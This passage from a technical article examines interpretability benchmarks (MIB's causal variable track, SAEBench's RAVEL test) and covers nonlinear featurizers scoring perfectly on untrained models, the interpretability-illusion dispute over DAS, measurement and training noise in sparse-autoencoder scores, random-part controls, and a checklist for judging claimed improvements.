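4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Therefore, for any algorithm that solves the task, some invertible featurizer aligns the network with it perfectly, meaning that every swap of a variable has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts.

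The premises are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, before training, the second almost surely holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be unable to make certain words the most likely, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word.

A simplified example shows how the construction works. Suppose a featurizer turns the hidden state for each prompt into two entries, a country and a serial number that identifies the prompt:

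| Prompt | Features | After swapping in Japan | The inverse returns a state that gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the country of" | (France, 1) | (Japan, 1) | "Japan" |
| "People in Paris speak" | (France, 2) | (Japan, 2) | "French" |

No real prompt has the features (Japan, 1) or (Japan, 2), so nothing in the network determines which hidden states they should stand for, and the featurizer's designer can choose. By the third premise, there is a state that makes the network answer "Japan" and another that makes it answer "French", and the designer assigns them accordingly. Country and language are separated entirely within the featurizer, so the swap gets full marks for both cause and isolation even if the network has no separate representation of the country.

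The trick depends on the serial number revealing which question the prompt contains. It is much harder at the last token of "Paris" when the city comes before the question, because the hidden vector there can't depend on the question. The featurizer would need a single vector that makes the model answer "Japan" to one later question and "French" to another. The third premise doesn't guarantee that such a vector exists. If it does, the model can at least process the two attributes separately.

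RAVEL's isolation score is better evidence at the city's token than at the end of the prompt, because by the end the model has already processed the question. MIB runs its baselines at both tokens and keeps the better result at each layer. Reporting the two results separately would make a gain from a nonlinear featurizer easier to judge.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem only says that a suitable featurizer exists. To find out whether training can discover one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds: single neurons, a rotation as in DAS, and a reversible network called a RevNet. A RevNet layer splits the vector into two halves and changes one half at a time:

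y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

F and G can be neural networks of any complexity, but the layer is still easy to invert. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ gives x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then gives x₁. A stack of these layers would meet MIB's requirement that a featurizer be invertible, so the requirement barely limits the featurizer's complexity.

The first experiment used a small three-layer network that takes four lists of numbers. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers "true" if both checks have the same result. With a rotation, researchers could find variables for these checks in the early layers, but accuracy dropped substantially in the third. With a ten-layer RevNet, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop isn't enough to show where the network keeps the variables.

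The most complex featurizers also reached more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. But when the hypothesized variable was a copy of the first list, accuracy stayed around 50% for all three kinds of featurizer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their RevNet was too small for this variable.

The second experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The causal variable was the order of the names, which determines whether the first or the second person receives the object. Only the two larger models learn this task. But with a RevNet at the middle layer, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for untrained models of every size. It was lower for the two small models after full training, even though they had learned some English.

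Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through its training. It began to solve the task around step 3,000. The score with an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect at every step, including before training, so it did not measure what the model had learned. The score with a rotation rose roughly along with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

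This is a good practical argument for rotations, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't make it formal. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that a rotation can learn part of a task too. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which methods of this kind scored above chance on random models.

The problem is less serious because the learned featurizer had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that didn't occur in training. The perfect scores apparently depended on the particular names, much as the serial numbers in the example depend on particular prompts.

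### The dispute over straight directions

A similar problem can arise without any nonlinear function. Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued that swaps like those in DAS can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the swap changes the model's answer by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature the researcher was looking for. Their argument started a dispute, which Sutter and colleagues recount.

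Suppose a hidden vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for cities in France and 1 for cities in Japan, but later layers ignore it, and the model gets the country from somewhere else. The second is 0 on every prompt, though later layers would answer "Japan" if it were ever 1. Paris is then (−1, 0) and Tokyo is (1, 0):

| What the researcher swaps | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | France |
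| Second number | (−1, 0) | France |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | France |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Japan |

The cities differ along the diagonal direction because the first number differs between them, but a swap along that direction changes both numbers. This gives the second number a value it never has on a real prompt. DAS would tend to find this direction, because any swap that produces "Japan" lowers its loss.

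Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that such illusions may be artifacts of how researchers evaluate the swap, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the diagonal direction is a cause in the sense that changing it changes the answer, but it isn't part of how the model normally gets from "Paris" to "France". Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the criticism and the reply.

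For a benchmark meant to show how a model represents a concept, the route the model normally uses matters more. One warning sign that is easy to check for is a direction that changes the answer when swapping the whole vector doesn't. This happens in the example, but it can also happen for a harmless reason. On MCQA, the whole vector carries other information that interferes with the swap. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether the edited vectors resemble any that the model produces on real prompts.

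### Help from the choice of token

The function that picks the token can also contribute to a high score. On the multiple-choice tasks, MIB's baselines intervene either at the last token or at the letter of the correct choice. To find that letter, the function has to use information about which choice is correct.

Swapping the letter there can change the answer even when the swap is made in the first layers, before the model has compared any of the choices with the question. A high score in those layers doesn't show that the model has already worked out the answer, because the researcher's function supplied that information.

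Mueller and colleagues chose a few candidate tokens by hand and tried each. HyperDAS, a 2025 extension of DAS by Sun and colleagues, automates this search with a hypernetwork, a network that generates the settings of another network. This saves work but gives the method more freedom to fit the expected answers. Sutter and colleagues cite the HyperDAS paper among those raising the concern that such methods may add new information to a model. Researchers comparing HyperDAS with ordinary DAS should therefore also run DAS on the tokens that HyperDAS selected, to separate the benefit of better locations from that of better features.

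### Which safeguards MIB applies

| Safeguard | Does the causal variable track apply it? |
|---|---|
| Private test set | Yes, though the dataset table lists only one test set for RAVEL |
| New names and templates in the test set | Yes for indirect object identification, but Mueller and colleagues describe no such split for cities |
| Pairs whose answer should stay the same | Yes for cities and for some addition and answer-position pairs, but not for the answer letter |
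| Limit on the featurizer's complexity | No, it only has to be invertible |
| Comparison with a randomly initialized model | No |

Indirect object identification includes a test on unfamiliar names, the kind of test that exposed the RevNets. But nobody entered this task in 2025, and the largest gains were on cities, where such a test may be missing. Testing the new methods on unfamiliar cities, as the original RAVEL experiments did, would be an easy improvement.

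A limit on complexity is harder to agree on. If MIB allowed only rotations, it would miss any variable that a model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend that researchers decide case by case, using a linear featurizer when they have reason to expect a linear encoding and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. The leaderboard could help by showing each featurizer's complexity next to its score.

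Random controls would be more informative, and MIB's circuit track already compares each method with randomly chosen circuits. In the causal variable track, an entrant could train the same featurizer on a copy of the language model with random weights. If the featurizer scores 70 on the real model and 68 on the random copy, the 70 is almost no evidence about the real model.

Another control is to test the methods on a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 Small would work for MCQA, since it answers only 6% of the questions correctly and MIB leaves it out of that task for this reason. If a featurizer seems to find the answer position in GPT-2 Small, and makes it print the right letters after a swap, the featurizer has probably learned to answer the questions itself.

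## Deciding whether a difference in score is real

Suppose one autoencoder design scores 61 on SAEBench's RAVEL test and another scores 59. The first design may be better, but chance can also produce a gap this size.

Measurement noise comes from random choices in the test, for instance when it samples examples and trains the mask. Researchers therefore get a slightly different score for the same autoencoder each time they run the test. Scores also vary because of training noise. If researchers retrain the same design from different random starting values, they get different latents and a different score.

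Repeating the test on one autoencoder averages out the measurement noise but does not measure the training noise. To draw a conclusion about a design rather than one trained copy of it, researchers have to account for both.

In 2026, Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, measured both kinds of noise for six of the benchmark's metrics. He also checked whether the metrics improve as an autoencoder trains, and whether they agree with the truth on artificial data whose correct features are known.

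### Repeating the test on one autoencoder

Chanin ran each measure five times, each time with a new random seed, on the Gemma Scope autoencoder that averaged 70.6 on RAVEL. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the smallest gap that researchers should treat as a real difference when they test two autoencoders once each. If the two were equally good, noise would produce a gap at least that large in only one comparison in twenty.

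| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest gap that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, total score | 70.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RAVEL, cause | 67.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| RAVEL, isolation | 73.6 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 72.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 17.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 9.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

RAVEL's total score varies much less than its two components, cause and isolation. Its standard deviation is 0.1 points, but would be about 1.3 if the components varied independently. So when the cause score is high, the isolation score must be low by almost the same amount. The mask apparently reaches a different balance each time between changing the target attribute and protecting the others. A five-point gain in the cause score alone may reflect only a shift in that balance.

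On a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents, the total had a standard deviation of 0.3. That is still small.

### Following the scores through training

A measure of quality should rise while an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and tested each at 28 points during training. RAVEL's total score rose steadily for all four, but SCR and TPP fell for all four with 50 or more latents deleted. SCR fell for the two BatchTopK autoencoders even with 10 deleted.

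He also calculated the ratio of how much scores differ between the four autoencoders to how much each autoencoder's score changes between neighboring checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the choice of checkpoint affects the score as much as the choice of autoencoder. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, and 2.6 for RAVEL's total score. It was 1 or less for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores.

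These four autoencoders were deliberately very different. For a harder comparison, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differ in a single setting, the number of nested levels in each training step, and trained each from three seeds. He then divided the variation in each score among its sources. For RAVEL's total:

- 25% came from the variant
- 26% came from the training seed
- 49% came from the checkpoint

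This was one of the better results. Of the 34 scores he examined, the variant explained more than 20% of the variation in only seven, and four of those seven measure basic properties such as reconstruction. Even so, the variant with the best RAVEL score was not the same for all three seeds. Researchers who trained each variant only once could easily have found one to be the best by chance.

### Comparing the scores with the truth

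A measure can be stable and still give high scores to the wrong autoencoders. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on artificial hidden vectors built from 16,384 known features. He then checked whether the autoencoders with higher scores had latents closer to those features.

Sparse probing with 16 latents tracked the truth reasonably well, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the type of task. TPP with 10 latents deleted had a correlation of about zero. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents deleted but −0.64 with 500, which means that better autoencoders tended to score lower when 500 were deleted. Even with 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin had constructed from the known features.

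He advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. SAEBench's case for the Matryoshka design relies partly on SCR, so this advice weakens it. When Ghosh and colleagues retrained the designs, Matryoshka led BatchTopK on SCR by about 10 points in the smaller dictionary, far more than measurement noise can explain. But it is unclear how much we can infer about the latents from a higher SCR score. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features occur or how much their strengths vary, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

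RAVEL can't be used in this test because the artificial vectors don't come from a language model that could answer questions about Paris. RAVEL's scores are repeatable and improve with training, but it is unknown whether autoencoders with truer features score higher.

Reconstruction error can't replace a test of whether features match concepts, even though it separates autoencoders so well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes another experiment with artificial data, in which four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 true features, mostly the most frequent ones.

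### How large a gap has to be

Estimating training noise requires several copies of the same design. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) provides these for BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. One BatchTopK configuration with 16,000 latents had the following scores over five training seeds:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
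| Total | 71.7 | 0.9 |
| Cause | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| Isolation | 73.6 | 2.1 |

The 0.9 includes measurement noise, because each copy also went through the test. If the two kinds of noise are independent, their squares add up:

(total spread)² = (training noise)² + (measurement noise)²

If measurement noise is 0.3, as it is for Chanin's smaller autoencoder, training noise is √(0.81 − 0.09), or about 0.85, so nearly all of the spread comes from training. Testing the same copies again would barely reduce it, so researchers have to train more copies.

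A standard deviation of 0.9 is also high for this study. The 16 configurations it lists for the two designs have standard deviations from 0.2 to 0.9, and pooling them gives about 0.5.

If researchers train n copies of each design, the smallest gap between the two averages that should count is

gap = t × s × √(2/n)

Here s is the standard deviation between copies. The factor t corrects for having estimated s from few copies, and is 2.78 for three copies of each design and 2.31 for five. For single copies, the table uses 2.78 and assumes that s comes from five earlier runs. (Chanin's text gives gaps of 1.6s and 1.0s for three and five copies, but his formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s.)

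| Copies of each design | Gap needed if s = 0.5 | Gap needed if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, Matryoshka's largest RAVEL lead over BatchTopK was 2.3 points. If each score comes from one copy, that lead counts as real when s is 0.5 but not when s is 0.9. With three copies of each design, it would count as real in both cases.

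Researchers planning an experiment need somewhat more copies than the table suggests. If the true gap is exactly as large as the one in the table, the measured gap will fall short of it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap, a common rule of thumb is

copies of each design ≈ 16 × (s / gap)²

plus one or two when the result is small. With s at 0.9, a true gap of 2.3 points takes about four copies of each design, and a gap of one point takes about 14. Each of Chanin's longer training runs took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics card, so proving a one-point improvement at that length would take about two weeks on one card.

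The October study has five copies of each design at an intended L0 of 400, which is enough to check the Matryoshka lead. With 16,000 latents, BatchTopK scored 72.9 and Matryoshka 73.1. With 65,000, BatchTopK scored 74.0 and Matryoshka 73.7. Both gaps are too small to count as real differences. This agrees with SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka is often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200, but it doesn't show whether Matryoshka has an advantage in sparser autoencoders.

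The study's own method, BeFOND, leads by more than noise can explain. BeFOND has no encoder and uses repeated steps to find which latents are active, so that latents with similar directions compete to explain the same part of the vector. With 524,000 latents, it averaged 82.7 over three copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best BatchTopK configuration scored 74.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. BeFOND's score is only about four points below SAEBench's supervised skyline of 87.

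BeFOND's lead could have other explanations. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. RAVEL scores also tend to rise with L0, and the main comparison lists an intended L0 for the ordinary autoencoders but not for BeFOND.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Even a gap that is clearly larger than the noise may not come from better features. One way to check is to also score autoencoders that couldn't learn good features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first keeps the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and the second does the same with the encoder's. The third, called soft-frozen, starts with random decoder directions and trains them, but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

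For BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the means and standard deviations over three seeds were as follows:

| Version | Variation reproduced | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72.0 ± 4.9 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 72.8 ± 3.8 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 64.1 ± 2.7 |
| Random decoder | 43% | 56.2 ± 2.7 |

Only the soft-frozen version scores about as well as full training on RAVEL. The fully random decoder scores 16 points lower, not far above the floor of 50, and the difference is statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that RAVEL can't be used to distinguish learned directions from random ones is therefore too strong.

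The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each latent has a great deal of room to learn. Tightening the limit shows what this room is worth:

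| Minimum similarity to the random start | RAVEL |
|---|---|
| No limit | 72.0 |
| 0.8 | 72.8 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.95 | 68.1 |
| 1 (never changes) | 56.2 |

The RAVEL score rises steeply when the directions can move a little and then levels off. Learning the directions does seem to raise the score, but a dictionary that is free to match the model's features and one whose latents can only move partway toward them score almost the same. A good RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that individual latents point in the right direction.

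Full training and the soft-frozen decoder may not actually be tied. With three copies of each and standard deviations of four to five points, the fully trained version could be anywhere from about nine points better to eleven points worse. These standard deviations are much larger than the 0.2 to 0.9 points in the October study, for reasons that are unclear.

At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored only 51 and 53, and the restricted versions scored 48 to 52. The paper also presents these close scores as confirmation, but they can't be used to judge random features because every version scored near the floor. Across all layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 20 of the 30 RAVEL comparisons.

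As a cruder control, Chanin shuffled a trained autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents, so that each latent fired on the same tokens but added the wrong direction. The RAVEL score fell from 69.7 to 29.0. Sparse probing stayed at 86 because it doesn't use the decoder. RAVEL easily detects a broken autoencoder, but the soft-frozen version is a harder test because the rest of the autoencoder learns to work with the restricted directions.

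SAEBench includes a control that replaces the language model with a randomly initialized Pythia-1B, and TPP scores were higher on it than on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues say this is because TPP isn't suited to comparing language models. That is a reasonable defense of comparisons within one model, but Chanin found that TPP is unreliable there too. RAVEL has no equivalent control, since a randomly initialized model can't name the country a city is in, with or without a swap.

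### Why scores from SAEBench and MIB can't be compared

SAEBench's supervised skyline scores 87, while DAS scores between 57 and 75 on MIB's city attributes. It would be a mistake to conclude that SAEBench has the better supervised method, because the two suites run the test differently:

| | SAEBench skyline | DAS in MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B |
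| Layers | Layer 12 only | Mean over many layers |
| Token | Last token of the entity's name | Better of two tokens at each layer |
| Attributes | Average of three for cities and three for Nobel laureates | Three for cities, scored separately |
| Selection of data | The 500 entities and 90 templates that the model completes best | All pairs that the model answers correctly |
| What training adjusts | A full rotation and a mask | A fixed number of directions, one eighth of the dimensions |
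| Training length | 7,000 examples, ten passes | About 30,000 examples, one pass |
| Reconstruction error of autoencoders in the same suite | Dropped | Kept |

Two of these differences may account for much of the gap. DAS scores 75 for the continent in Gemma-2 when averaged over layers, but 85 at its best layer, close to 87. The Nobel laureates also make SAEBench's test easier. In Gupte and colleagues' experiment, including them raised an autoencoder's average from 58 to 70. If they raise the skyline's score similarly, its score on cities alone would be well below 87.

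Reconstruction error affects how far the autoencoders in each suite score below the rotations, but it doesn't directly affect the rotations' own scores of 87 and 75, because a rotation loses no information.

A safer comparison is the share of the distance from 50 to the supervised score that the latents cover in each suite. For the continent in Gemma-2, MIB's latents score 64 and DAS scores 75, so the latents cover 14 of 25 points, or 56%. The Gemma Scope autoencoder that Chanin tested covers 20.6 of 37 points in SAEBench, also 56%. The match is a coincidence, given how much else differs, but it suggests that the two suites' results for autoencoders differ less than their raw scores do.

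### A checklist for claimed improvements

1. Did the same researchers train and test both designs on the same language model, layer and text, with dictionaries of the same size?
2. Do the designs have a similar L0 and reconstruct equally well? Among the Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,000 latents that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* lists, raising L0 from 82 to 176 came with a gain of 2.5 points.
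3. How many copies of each design did they train, and is the gap large enough for that number? Repeated tests of one copy don't count as extra copies.
4. How many settings did they try before reporting the best? With a spread of 0.9, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 1.4 points above their average by luck.
5. Are the scores well above those of a method that changes nothing, and of autoencoders with random parts trained on the same data?
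6. Did the total score improve, or only cause or isolation?
7. Does the improvement also appear in sparse probing with many datasets, or only in SCR and TPP?
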